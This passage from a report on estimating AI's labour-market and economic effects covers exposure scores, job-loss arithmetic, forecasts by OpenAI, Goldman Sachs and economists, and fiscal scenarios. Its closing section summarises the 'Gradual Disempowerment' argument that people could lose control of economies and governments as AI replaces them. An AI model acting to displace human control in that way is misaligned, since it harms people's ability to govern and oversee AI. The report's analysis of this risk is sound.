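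IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, by one of the same researchers, gives a range of 14 to 51 per cent for occupations with high direct exposure. The range includes ratings by GPT-4, the model used in 2023, which then gave an average direct exposure of 0.14. Its ends also differ by a factor of 3.6, so the older model may account for the low end. If so, some of the spread may reflect real progress in AI and not just unreliable raters. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* quotes a more basic objection from Yin and colleagues, that the method is circular because the technology being studied is also used to do the measuring. They recommend that studies report results from several models.

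A different rubric produced much closer agreement. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) compares three models from different developers, whose mean scores across occupations were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100. All three sets of scores correlated with the 2023 scores at about 0.92. Excluding tasks that the models considered physically infeasible for AI reduced that correlation to around 0.4. Much of the agreement with the 2023 scores therefore comes from the shared judgment that AI can't do physical work. Agreement is much weaker for office work, which matters to an assessor who wants to compare accountants with auditors.

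Indices built by different methods agree even less. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025) compared scores from about a decade of studies, based on sources such as patents, surveys and the skills each job needs. On average, one score explained only 11 per cent of the variation in another.

Frank and colleagues then checked the scores against records of who received unemployment benefits in each US state from 2010 to 2020. For each group of occupations, they calculated the proportion of workers on benefits each month. The best single score explained 10.7 per cent of the variation in this proportion. An ensemble of all the scores, with weights fitted to the data, explained 29.8 per cent. Adding the scores to a model that already included education, skills, season and state raised the share explained from 57.4 to 75.5 per cent.

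This is a good reason not to rely on one index, but it is weak evidence about today's AI. Nearly all of the data come from before chatbots like ChatGPT existed, and the ensemble includes scores for robots and ordinary computer use. The language-model score from *GPTs are GPTs* received a negative weight, so other things being equal, more exposed occupations had slightly less unemployment. The ensemble may predict well partly because its scores describe what kind of job someone has. Frank and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation, and an ensemble that predicted unemployment in 2015 may work poorly in 2027.

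### What exposure leaves out

Every score built from tasks assumes that a job is the sum of its tasks. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis would be largely invalid if this assumption is wrong. In *AI Exposure Scores*, a review from the AI company Cohere's research lab, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) argue that task lists miss tacit knowledge, meaning things people know how to do but cannot fully put into words. An experienced accountant may sense that a set of accounts is too tidy, and no task listed in O\*NET covers that. Lund and colleagues add that the models in Yin's study differed most on supervisors and on jobs that mix mental and physical work, where this kind of judgement matters a great deal.

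The links between tasks can make a score too high or too low. If every task depends on the others, a person who must still do one of them may keep the whole job. Massenkoff and McCrory cite a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which employment might fall only once AI has reached all of a job's tasks to some degree. Gupta and Kumar (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* that agents remove this protection because they coordinate the tasks themselves. In the paper's hypothetical example, a system closes the monthly books at 80 per cent of a bookkeeper's quality, and one person corrects the errors of fifty such systems. An employer would then have little reason to keep bookkeepers for the remaining work.

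Their argument applies directly to the accounting agent, but the ratio of one reviewer to fifty systems is doubtful. If a fifth of each bookkeeper's work still needs a person, fifty systems leave enough work for ten people. One reviewer could cope only if most errors were quick to find and fix. The company could test this in a trial by recording how long people spend correcting the agent's accounts.

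Jobs with the same exposure score could also change in different ways, depending on which tasks AI takes over. Lund and colleagues describe a study of job adverts in 39 countries by Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey, which separates automation that raises the expertise a job requires from automation that lowers it. Only automation that lowers it predicted stagnant wages and job losses. If AI matches invoices, an accountant's remaining work may require more expertise. If AI makes the difficult judgements and leaves a person to upload files, the job may become easier to fill and worse paid.

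O\*NET describes American jobs, so researchers elsewhere have to match its occupations to their own country's categories, and some don't match well. Lund and colleagues note that O\*NET has no separate category for data workers, many of them in poorer countries, who label the examples AI models learn from. The same job title can also cover different work in different countries. A bookkeeper in a country where small shops keep paper records does more work that a language model can't do, so an American score would overstate the exposure. Instead of borrowing American tasks, *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) has nine AI models rate 44 British tasks separately for each of 25 groups of occupations. This solves the problem for Britain only, and it still relies on AI models as raters.

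Finally, a high score does not mean that an employer will adopt AI. The law may require a person to sign the accounts, or clients may insist on dealing with a person. Workers' wishes can matter too, and Lund and colleagues cite a survey of 1,500 workers by Yijia Shao and others that identifies tasks workers do not want automated even where AI could do them. Massenkoff and McCrory recall an earlier measure that classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to being moved abroad. Ten years later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing healthily.

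## Estimating how many people will lose work

To convert an exposure score into a number of lost jobs, an assessor must estimate how much of the work employers will hand over to AI, how much labour that saves per unit of output, and how much more customers will buy once the price falls. A modest change in any of these estimates can change the result from a large loss of jobs to no loss.

### From exposure to lost jobs

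Suppose that 1.5 million people work as bookkeepers in the countries where the accounting agent is on sale. The agent saves half the time their tasks take, after allowing for the time people spend checking it, and employers use it for 40 per cent of all bookkeeping. (Every figure in this example is illustrative.) The labour needed for each set of books falls by 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. The number of jobs left is:

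Jobs after = jobs before × (1 − time saved × adoption) × (1 + growth in output)

If output grows by 10 per cent, employment falls to 1.5 million × 0.8 × 1.1 = 1.32 million, a loss of 180,000 jobs. If output grows by 25 per cent, employment stays at 1.5 million. The table shows the change in jobs at other rates of adoption.

| Adoption | Output unchanged | Output up 10% | Output up 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
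| 20% | −150,000 | −15,000 | +187,500 |
| 40% | −300,000 | −180,000 | 0 |
| 60% | −450,000 | −345,000 | −187,500 |

The bookkeepers are equally exposed in all nine cases.

Adoption usually lags well behind what AI can do. In Goldman Sachs' *How will AI impact the labor market*, a podcast transcript from July 2026, Neil Thompson of MIT points out that even a system with all the information it needs must still be worth its cost. Thompson expects large businesses to automate before small ones. Adoption in the formula must therefore mean the share of the work rather than the share of firms, since 10 per cent of firms may do half the work.

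In Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet*, Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School estimates that AI could automate or assist with 41 per cent of work tasks. He also estimates that only about a third of companies' AI experiments succeed, possibly because of faulty data or untrained staff. Fuller expects adoption to rise as cheaper, specialised agents arrive. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, also in the Goldman Sachs transcript, expects AI to spread slowly because it lacks reliable, easy-to-use applications. The accounting agent is meant to be reliable and easy to use, so its maker can't use Acemoglu's argument to predict slow adoption of its own product.

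Growth in output depends on how strongly demand responds to price, which economists call elasticity. An elasticity of −1.5 means that a 10 per cent price cut raises sales by 15 per cent. If wages were a bookkeeping firm's only cost and it passed on the whole saving, its price would fall by 20 per cent, and an elasticity of −1.25 would be enough to save every job. But the firm also pays for rent, software and the agent. If its price fell by only 10 per cent, the elasticity would have to be −2.5. That seems unlikely for bookkeeping, which many companies buy because the law requires it.

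Jobs can also disappear without anyone being dismissed. Suppose the 180,000 jobs go over five years, or 36,000 a year, and 5 per cent of bookkeepers (75,000) retire or leave each year anyway. Employers could then make the whole cut by replacing only about half of those who leave. The people who lose out would be the trainees employers never hired, and a count of layoffs would not include them.

A headcount can also miss changes in pay. Thompson gives the example of satellite navigation, which took over the most expert part of a taxi driver's job. Many more people could then do the job, so the number of drivers rose and their wages fell. Spellcheckers took over the least expert part of proofreading, which left fewer proofreaders on better pay. In the job-advert study that Lund and colleagues describe, pay followed this pattern but the number of jobs did not.

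### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI has tried to go beyond exposure for nearly the whole American workforce. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, sorts 921 occupations, with about 148 million jobs, by three questions:

1. Can people use AI extensively in this occupation? If not, the job is likely to see less immediate change.
2. Will AI probably reduce the number of workers needed? If not, because lower prices attract enough new business, the job may grow.
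3. Could the work be done with much less human involvement? If so, the job is at high risk of automation. If not, it will reorganise around the tasks that still need a person.

The table gives the results, with examples from OpenAI's own summary, *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026). "Exposed" is the share of working time spent on tasks that AI could affect, and "in use" is the share on which people already use ChatGPT, by OpenAI's estimate.

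| Group | Share of jobs | Examples | Exposed | In use | Unemployment, early 2024 and early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | Data-entry clerks, some bookkeepers | 90.0% | 23.8% | 3.3%, 3.6% |
| Will reorganise | 24% | Accountants, lawyers, teachers | 67.1% | 14.9% | 2.9%, 3.2% |
| Grow with AI | 12% | Tutors, personal financial advisers | 72.4% | 22.7% | 3.5%, 3.8% |
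| Less immediate change | 46% | Electricians, roofers | 27.4% | 6.4% | 4.5%, 5.1% |

Both Richmond and OpenAI stress that the shares are not forecasts of job loss, so the 18 per cent of jobs in the high-risk group may not all disappear. Jobs in the other 82 per cent could also be lost, because Richmond's "reorganise" group covers jobs where employment may fall while some workers remain necessary. The two groups together make up 42 per cent of jobs, or about 62 million.

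The accounting agent would affect two of the groups. Some bookkeepers are at high risk, while accountants are in the group whose jobs will reorganise, because clients and institutions still need a person to exercise judgement and take responsibility. An assessor who treated bookkeepers and accountants as one group would miss this difference.

The framework is built on better questions than an exposure score is, but OpenAI's own models supplied many of the answers. Richmond used GPT-5.4 to judge how far each occupation needs a human, and GPT models to estimate how much more of each occupation's output customers would buy over two to three years if the price fell by 10 per cent. Richmond calls the results largely consistent with published research, but the models' elasticities for teachers range from −0.3 to −0.45, and the study of Wisconsin teachers that Richmond cites found −0.72. Richmond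 also puts demand for software developers' work among the most responsive to price, which suggests the occupation will grow, but OpenAI's summary lists it among the jobs that will reorganise.

Richmond also treats ChatGPT use as a check on the framework, because use is about three times as high in the high-risk group as in jobs facing less immediate pressure. But use is almost as high in the jobs that should grow (22.7 per cent against 23.8), so the check shows that people use ChatGPT more in exposed jobs and does little to show which of those jobs will shrink.

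Unemployment data do not yet support the sorting either. Unemployment rose by 0.6 percentage points among workers whose jobs should change least, and by 0.3 points in each of the other groups. Richmond reports this openly and concludes that AI's effect on the labour market is still hard to identify.

OpenAI has a commercial interest because it sells the technology. Its models also supplied the ratings, and outsiders cannot repeat the check because the usage data are OpenAI's own. This doesn't make the framework wrong, but the accounting agent's maker should replace the models' rough estimates of demand with evidence from its own customers, such as how much extra work accounting firms took on after they cut their fees.

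### Goldman Sachs's 9 per cent

Goldman Sachs starts from the whole economy instead of individual occupations. Its economist Joseph Briggs assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15 per cent. He then uses the historical relationship between productivity gains from technology and the displacement of workers to estimate that AI will displace about 9 per cent of US workers, or 15 million people, over ten years. That is about 0.6 per cent of workers for each 1 per cent gain in productivity, so at the same ratio a 30 per cent gain would displace 18 per cent.

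*AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the bank expected AI to displace 6 to 7 per cent of workers, within a range of 3 to 14 per cent. That estimate and the later one, 9 per cent, made the same assumption about productivity. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* attributes the later figure to a new method, based on the flow of workers out of existing jobs. The new method therefore added roughly four million people to the forecast. In October 2026 Briggs described the 9 per cent as an upper figure and added that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3 per cent.

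Briggs expects new jobs to absorb displaced workers in the long run. The US economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million. A 5 per cent increase in job creation would add 1.5 million jobs a year, or 15 million over the decade. This assumes that displaced people can do the new jobs, but a dismissed bookkeeper would need years of training to become a nurse, however many vacancies hospitals have.

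Other forecasts measure different things. Acemoglu expects net job losses of less than 2 to 4 per cent within five years. AP's *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group estimate that AI could eliminate as many as 25 million US jobs in five years, an annual rate more than three times Goldman Sachs's. An assessor who quotes any of these figures should say whether it measures people who have to change jobs, jobs that disappear or the change in total employment.

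Briggs's work on timing may be more useful than the 9 per cent figure. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady during periods of economic growth and fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. Briggs also studied 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted. For each percentage point by which national unemployment rose, employment in these occupations fell by an extra 4 per cent over five years. If that pattern held for the 1.5 million bookkeepers, a recession that raised unemployment by three points would eliminate an extra 180,000 jobs, as many as the agent eliminated in the example. Few job losses during a few years of economic growth would therefore be poor evidence that the agent is harmless.

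### Young workers and missing hires

The clearest signs of an effect so far come from records of young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used data from ADP, a large American payroll company, and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. They controlled for shocks to individual firms, so the fall is not just due to exposed firms doing badly. More experienced workers in the same occupations saw no such fall.

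*You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reaches a similar result from official records that match employers to employees. It groups jobs by industry and state. In the most exposed fifth of these groups, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after the release of ChatGPT, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. This fits the fall in young people's job starts that Massenkoff and McCrory found in exposed occupations.

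The timing makes it hard to attribute the whole decline to AI. Hiring in the Census data dropped immediately after ChatGPT came out, when few employers had had time to reorganise their work around it. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* dates the start of the deterioration even earlier. Some employers may have held back on hiring because they expected AI to improve, but the records cannot show their reasons.

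Danish data are more reassuring. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to administrative records of pay and hours. They compared how pay and hours changed after chatbots arrived for workers who did and did not use them, and for workers whose employers did and did not encourage their use. They found no significant effect on pay or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1 per cent.

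The average user saved only about 3 per cent of working time, so the formula would predict this result. Even if every bookkeeper used a tool that saved 3 per cent, and demand did not grow, only 45,000 of the 1.5 million jobs would be lost. An agent that does several days of work alone could save far more time. The surveys also reached people who already had jobs, so they are a weak test of whether firms had stopped hiring beginners.

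### Missing compared with what?

Counting jobs that employers never created requires an estimate of how many there would otherwise have been. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that funds retraining, estimated that the United States was short of 1.5 million white-collar jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) compares the actual total of about 31.9 million with the roughly 33.4 million there would have been if employment had stayed on its 2005 to 2019 growth path. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. That fall accounts for less than half of the shortfall, and much of the rest is growth that never happened. The researchers say that employers had mostly never hired the missing workers, rather than dismissing them.

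Gad Levanon, who has also written for the Burning Glass Institute, had earlier reached twice that figure in *Three Million Missing Jobs*. He counted all jobs in finance, information, and professional and business services, and extended their growth rate from 2015 to 2019, which was 1.9 per cent a year. By early 2026, employment in these industries was about 3 million jobs, or 8 per cent, below that trend. The estimate depends heavily on the years used to set the growth rate. At 1.4 per cent a year, the gap would have been about 1.9 million.

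Levanon argues that the aftereffects of the pandemic do not fully explain the gap. Employment in these industries had returned to its earlier trend by late 2022 and fell below it only afterwards. Information, the sector closest to technology companies, accounts for less than a tenth of the gap, so a correction for overhiring at those companies cannot explain most of it. Output kept growing while employment stalled, as one would expect if AI were doing some of the work.

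But other things changed as well. The Burning Glass researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. Goldman Sachs' *How will AI affect the US labor market* attributes slow job growth since the second half of 2025 to uncertainty about tariffs and a sharp fall in immigration. *No Country for Young Grads* (Levanon, Sigelman and colleagues, 2025) adds leaner staffing and a growing supply of graduates. RBC's *Frozen job ladder* argues that it is too early to blame AI, because the spread of computers and the internet brought productivity growth above 3 per cent a year and the latest American rate was only 0.8 per cent.

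Black Enterprise's *Workers Without College Degrees Are Thriving In A Tough Job Market* (2026) reports that unemployment among 22- to 34-year-olds without degrees has rarely been lower in two decades, while graduates of the same age have seldom had a harder time compared with graduates in the past. This difference counts against a purely general slowdown, because high interest rates alone would probably have hurt both groups. Either AI or a larger supply of graduates could explain it. AI may well account for part of the 1.5 million, but the trend line cannot show how much.

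Job adverts raise the same difficulty to a lesser extent. The Harvard Gazette mentions counts in which entry-level adverts fell by up to 73 per cent in four years. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of adverts was only 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average. Both findings can be true, because if adverts of every kind fell by half, the number of entry-level adverts would halve but their share would not change.

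### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026) reports that employers attributed 120,136 planned cuts to AI in the first nine months of 2026, about 21 per cent of all the cuts they announced. In September alone the share was about 9 per cent. TechTarget's *Is AI replacing jobs?* quotes the same firm's figure for the period since 2023, which is 3 per cent of all announced cuts. This figure is lower mainly because it includes years in which employers rarely mentioned AI.

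Even 120,136 is small beside the 29 million jobs that end in a normal year. It also counts planned layoffs and relies on the reasons employers give, and they may find it more flattering to blame AI than poor sales. "Because of AI" can also mean different things. When the software company Atlassian laid off about 1,600 people in March 2026, its co-founder said the cuts would help pay for investment in AI, which is different from having software do those people's work. But the count also misses jobs lost to AI when employers stop filling vacancies, since they have no layoffs to announce.

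Surveying workers gives a much higher estimate. In a YouGov survey from August 2026, about 3 per cent of respondents reported losing a job to AI. Three per cent of American workers would be about 5 million people, some 40 times the number of job cuts that employers had blamed on AI that year. Some of the difference arises because the survey question is not limited to nine months or to announced layoffs. But workers often have to guess why an employer let them go, and when so few people answer yes, a small number of mistaken answers can change the result considerably. Like the layoff figures, the survey would not count a graduate whom no firm ever hired.

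The company therefore needs to estimate the accounting agent's effects on hiring and dismissals separately. If it predicted 180,000 lost jobs and then checked only announced layoffs, it could find almost none and wrongly conclude that its forecast was too high.

### What losing a job costs

The severity of job displacement depends on what happens to people afterwards. Goldman Sachs studied 40 years of data on workers displaced by technology. According to Whiteboard Advisors, the main finding was that for a decade after losing their jobs, these workers earned less and had less job security than people who were never displaced. IBTimes UK reports that the bank also found they often lost more pay than people who lost work for other reasons. Retraining could help but did not guarantee another job.

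Workers who lose their jobs lose much more income when unemployment is high. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter used Social Security records to follow American men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs after holding them for at least three years. The men's lifetime loss of earnings averaged 1.4 years of their former pay if national unemployment was below 6 per cent when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent.

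Suppose that 60,000 of the 180,000 lost bookkeeping jobs end in dismissal and that each bookkeeper earned $45,000 a year. If their losses matched those of the men in the study, they would total about $3.8 billion in a strong economy and $7.6 billion in a weak one. Briggs's evidence suggests that employers make most such cuts when the economy is weak, so the higher figure deserves more weight. But the study covers long-serving men in mass layoffs, so a bookkeeper who leaves a small firm after a year might lose much less.

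These estimates omit people who were never hired. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* that Generation Z is not the group most at risk of lasting harm from displacement. Yet most of the fall in hiring has been among young people. Young workers may recover better than older ones from losing a job, but that does little to help a trainee accountant who never gets a first job.

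A national total can also hide severe local losses. The Harvard Gazette cites estimates that competition from cheap Chinese exports eliminated 1.5 to 2 million US jobs between 2000 and 2007. Spread evenly, those losses would have been a small part of normal turnover, but they devastated manufacturing towns in the Midwest and South. Bookkeepers work almost everywhere, which should limit the damage to any one place, but a town whose main employer processes other companies' invoices could lose much of its office work at once.

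## Estimating disruption to the whole economy

The calculation that gave 180,000 lost bookkeeping jobs leaves out changes in the rest of the economy. Repeating it for every occupation and adding up the results would give the wrong total, because a change in one occupation affects wages, spending and taxes in the others.

Suppose the 180,000 jobs paid $45,000 a year, or $8.1 billion in all. The figures in this example are illustrative. Some former bookkeepers apply for work as payroll clerks and receptionists, and pay in those jobs falls even if AI does none of that work. If the $8.1 billion becomes profit, total income stays the same, but it moves from workers who spent 95 cents of each dollar to shareholders who spend perhaps 60 cents. Spending then falls by about $2.8 billion, and shops need fewer staff. If accounting firms instead pass the saving on through lower fees, their clients have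 more to spend and other businesses may hire.

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) point out in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that a large shift from wages to profits raises the risk that demand falls short of what a country's economy could produce, even outside recessions, because rich people save a larger share of their income. The US government also taxes income from capital more lightly than wages, so its revenue depends on both the size of the gains from AI and who receives them.

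AI also affects the economy through interest rates and share prices. Faster growth usually raises interest rates, and heavy investment in computing and energy could raise them further, although foreign investment attracted by AI could hold them down. People whose shares have risen on hopes about AI may spend more before AI has raised output, and would presumably cut back if the shares fell.

Total employment can also recover even if the workers first affected do not. Dynan and colleagues cite research on the American towns and cities most exposed to Chinese imports in the 2000s. Employment there generally recovered in full, but almost entirely because new people entered the local job market.

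### Acemoglu's formula

Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist who expects AI to spread slowly, set out a simple way to estimate its effect on the whole economy in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated the gain in total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital:

Productivity gain = share of the economy affected × average cost saving

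The formula follows from Hulten's theorem. If AI makes a task cheaper, the economy gains in proportion to how much it spends on that task, so even a huge improvement in a task that accounts for very little spending adds little to the economy.

Acemoglu calculated the two inputs as follows:

1. About 19.9 per cent of work, weighted by pay, was exposed to AI, according to the 2023 scores from *GPTs are GPTs*.
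2. Employers would find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of that work within ten years. The share of the economy affected is therefore 0.199 × 0.23, or about 4.6 per cent.
3. AI would save 27 per cent of the labour cost of the affected tasks. Labour makes up a little over half of their total cost, so the average cost saving is about 14.4 per cent.

The productivity gain is 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66 per cent over ten years, which is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the early experiments had tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and he lowered the figure to 0.53 per cent to allow for harder ones. Output would rise somewhat more than productivity because firms would also invest more. Wan and colleagues report his GDP forecast as a total increase of roughly 0.9 to 1.6 per cent over the decade.

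All three inputs now look low. The exposure scores date from 2023, and newer ratings put more work within reach of AI. The 23 per cent comes from a study of computer vision, which often needs a costly custom-built system, whereas a firm can subscribe to a language model. The 27 per cent is the average of two experiments, one with customer-support staff (14 per cent) and one with people doing writing tasks (40 per cent). In both, AI assisted a person. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index now often finishes a project alone, which can save far more.

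If instead 40 per cent of work is exposed, half of that is profitable to hand over to AI, and AI saves half the labour cost, the gain is about 5.3 per cent over ten years, eight times Acemoglu's figure. These inputs are only illustrative. The saving in labour cost may matter most. *AI Economics* (2026) applies the same formula to Acemoglu's data and data from Anthropic, and finds that the entire gap between the results comes from how much time AI saves on each task.

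The formula also has omissions that better inputs would not fix. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a forum post, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but dismisses the most important channel, research and development, in one sentence. It argues that productivity growth might double if large amounts of computing power could produce discoveries in more fields.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is far more optimistic about growth. According to Wan and colleagues, he predicts that AI could enable sustained GDP growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year. At those rates, an economy would grow to between 2.6 and 6.2 times its original size in ten years. No plausible change to Acemoglu's inputs would sustain such growth, because making existing tasks cheaper adds to growth only until AI has taken them over. Amodei's forecast requires AI to keep producing new ideas,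 and requires factories, power stations and regulators to keep up with them.

The accounting agent contributes to both kinds of growth. Acemoglu's formula works well for its bookkeeping if the inputs are current, but does not cover the machine-learning experiments, which could matter much more if they speed up research.

### Four scenarios for the United States

Dynan and colleagues instead work out what would follow from four assumed scenarios. They start from Congressional Budget Office projections, in which productivity in most of the private sector grows by 1.1 per cent a year and federal debt reaches 175 per cent of GDP in 30 years. Each scenario adds further effects of AI to these projections.

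| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Federal debt after 30 years, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to present income | 39 points lower |
| 2. Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 49 points lower |
| 3. Jobs go and new ones appear | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth | About 49 points lower |
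| 4. Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 49 points lower |

In the third scenario, AI displaces one occupation after another, perhaps call-centre workers first and some kinds of lawyer later. New jobs appear, but many people lack the skills for them. About 3 million people are out of work because of AI at any given time, and many millions are affected at some point over a few decades. In the fourth scenario, 6 per cent of the labour force loses work permanently, which would be about 10 million people today. GDP is 35 per cent higher after 30 years, but people who keep their jobs are no better off apart from some improvement in government services.

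The last column shows how much the change in debt depends on how income is divided. The economy gains twice as much productivity growth in the fourth scenario as in the second, but debt falls by the same amount. Dynan and colleagues assume that the government collects 15 per cent of the extra income when it all goes to capital, compared with 25.9 per cent when the richest fifth receive it as a mixture of wages and profits. At the higher rate, debt in the fourth scenario would have fallen by 94 points.

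Even the favourable budget figures are partly misleading. Of the 39-point improvement in the first scenario, 30 points arise because pensions, public services and other spending grow more slowly than the economy, which governments have not usually allowed for long. Axios reports similar modelling by the Budget Lab at Yale, in which AI improves the public finances by less if many people lose their jobs and the government helps them. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings working paper, finds that the assumed rate of GDP growth affects projected deficits far more than anything else, so an error in that forecast affects the whole budget projection.

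Dynan and colleagues give no probabilities because they consider it "exceedingly difficult" to assign them. They wanted to find out which policies would help in each future, which didn't require knowing which future was most likely. They also acknowledge futures they did not model, including one in which AI changes little and one in which it helps lower earners most. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette, Elmendorf did call significant job losses very likely in the next couple of decades, but he expected most people who lose their jobs to find new work.

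This caution is reasonable, but it limits what an assessor can do with the scenarios. Without probabilities, an assessor cannot calculate an expected loss, and the actual outcome could be worse than any of the four. Some of the most reassuring results are assumed. In the third scenario, GDP does not suffer because Dynan and colleagues assume that the remaining workers make up for the missing ones, for example by working longer hours. They also leave out a possible shortage of demand in the fourth scenario, which could make that scenario considerably worse.

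### What experts forecast

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) sought the missing numbers through a survey, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. From October 2025 to February 2026, they surveyed economists, AI experts from companies and policy organisations, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public.

Each person gave two kinds of forecast. One reflected everything they expected to happen, and the others assumed that AI had reached a certain level by 2030:

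- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant and can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do.
- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and can compress years of research into months or days.

An ability counted only if AI could perform it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Economists gave the slow scenario an average probability of 38.6 per cent, the moderate one 47.4 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent.

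The table shows each group's median forecasts. Growth is the yearly average for 2045 to 2049. Participation, forecast for the start of 2050, is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6 per cent at the start of 2025.

| Group | People | Growth expected | Growth after rapid progress | Participation expected | Participation after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
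| Economists | 69 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 52 | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 401 | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

No group's median is close to Amodei's range, even for a world in which AI outperforms people at most things. The economists' main reasons were the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, shortages of energy and chips, and an ageing population. But they expected more than Acemoglu's formula gives. Their median forecast for productivity growth in 2050 was 1.5 per cent a year, near the 1.6 per cent in the first three scenarios by Dynan and colleagues.

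Participation falls partly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues attribute to AI roughly half of the fall after rapid progress, equivalent to about 10 million jobs. Economists expected unemployment of only 6 per cent in the same scenario, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. An assessor who watched only the unemployment rate could therefore miss most of the damage.

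They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80 per cent of all wealth by 2050 after rapid progress, up from 71.2 per cent in 2023. Median household income would still rise, from $80,610 in 2023 to about $100,000 after inflation.

The economists were very uncertain, which the median forecasts do not show. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist gave a one-in-ten chance that growth in 2050 would be 1 per cent or less and a one-in-ten chance that it would be 7 per cent or more. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts and found about a 14 per cent chance that labour-force participation would fall below 45 per cent, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

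Karger and colleagues then examined why the economists disagreed. Disagreement about how a given level of AI ability would affect the economy accounted for 16.1 per cent of the total variance in forecasts of growth in 2030, while disagreement about how fast AI would improve accounted for only 0.3 per cent. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. If this is right, better forecasts of AI's abilities would not resolve the disagreement. However, two economists could imagine quite different machines under the heading "rapid", and this method would count the resulting difference in their forecasts as a disagreement about economics.

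The forecasts also call for caution because only 3 per cent of the invited experts completed the survey, which took about eight hours. The survey page prominently displayed historical data, which may have drawn forecasts towards past trends. AI has also advanced since February 2026. The latest results on the Remote Labor Index, whose projects typically take people days, make slow progress look less likely than the economists thought. This may not change the economic forecasts much, because a separate panel surveyed in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability but made similar forecasts.

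### If nobody needs people's work

In all these forecasts people may become poorer or richer, but they keep control of their governments. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that they could lose it. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* summarises their argument, which needs no sudden AI takeover. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people control them openly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also serve people because they cannot run without them. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and officials, and culture needs human writers and audiences.
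2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in more and more of these roles, and organisations that refuse to use it fall behind.
3. As institutions come to need people less, they lose a reason to serve them. A strike achieves nothing if nobody needs the strikers.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in another. People with less income have less political influence, and a government that no longer depends on them has less reason to protect their income. AI-made media could meanwhile shape what they want and vote for.
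5. Eventually people can no longer reverse the process, which makes it an existential catastrophe.

The economists' guide compares this with countries that depend on oil or minerals. A government that depends on workers has to listen to them, but one funded by oil or minerals can serve the small elite that controls those resources. Dynan and colleagues quote a similar warning from Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, who expect political power to follow economic power and conclude that only spreading ownership of capital would keep power widely shared.

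One objection is that people's work will remain valuable. Dynan and colleagues expect strong demand for human carers, and the economists in the survey expected workers to receive 45 per cent of national income in 2050 even after rapid progress, compared with about 55 per cent now. These forecasts are a good reason to doubt that the process will be complete by 2050, but they are less reassuring about later decades. Some economists expect nearly all income to go to capital eventually, and people's influence could weaken well before their wages disappear.

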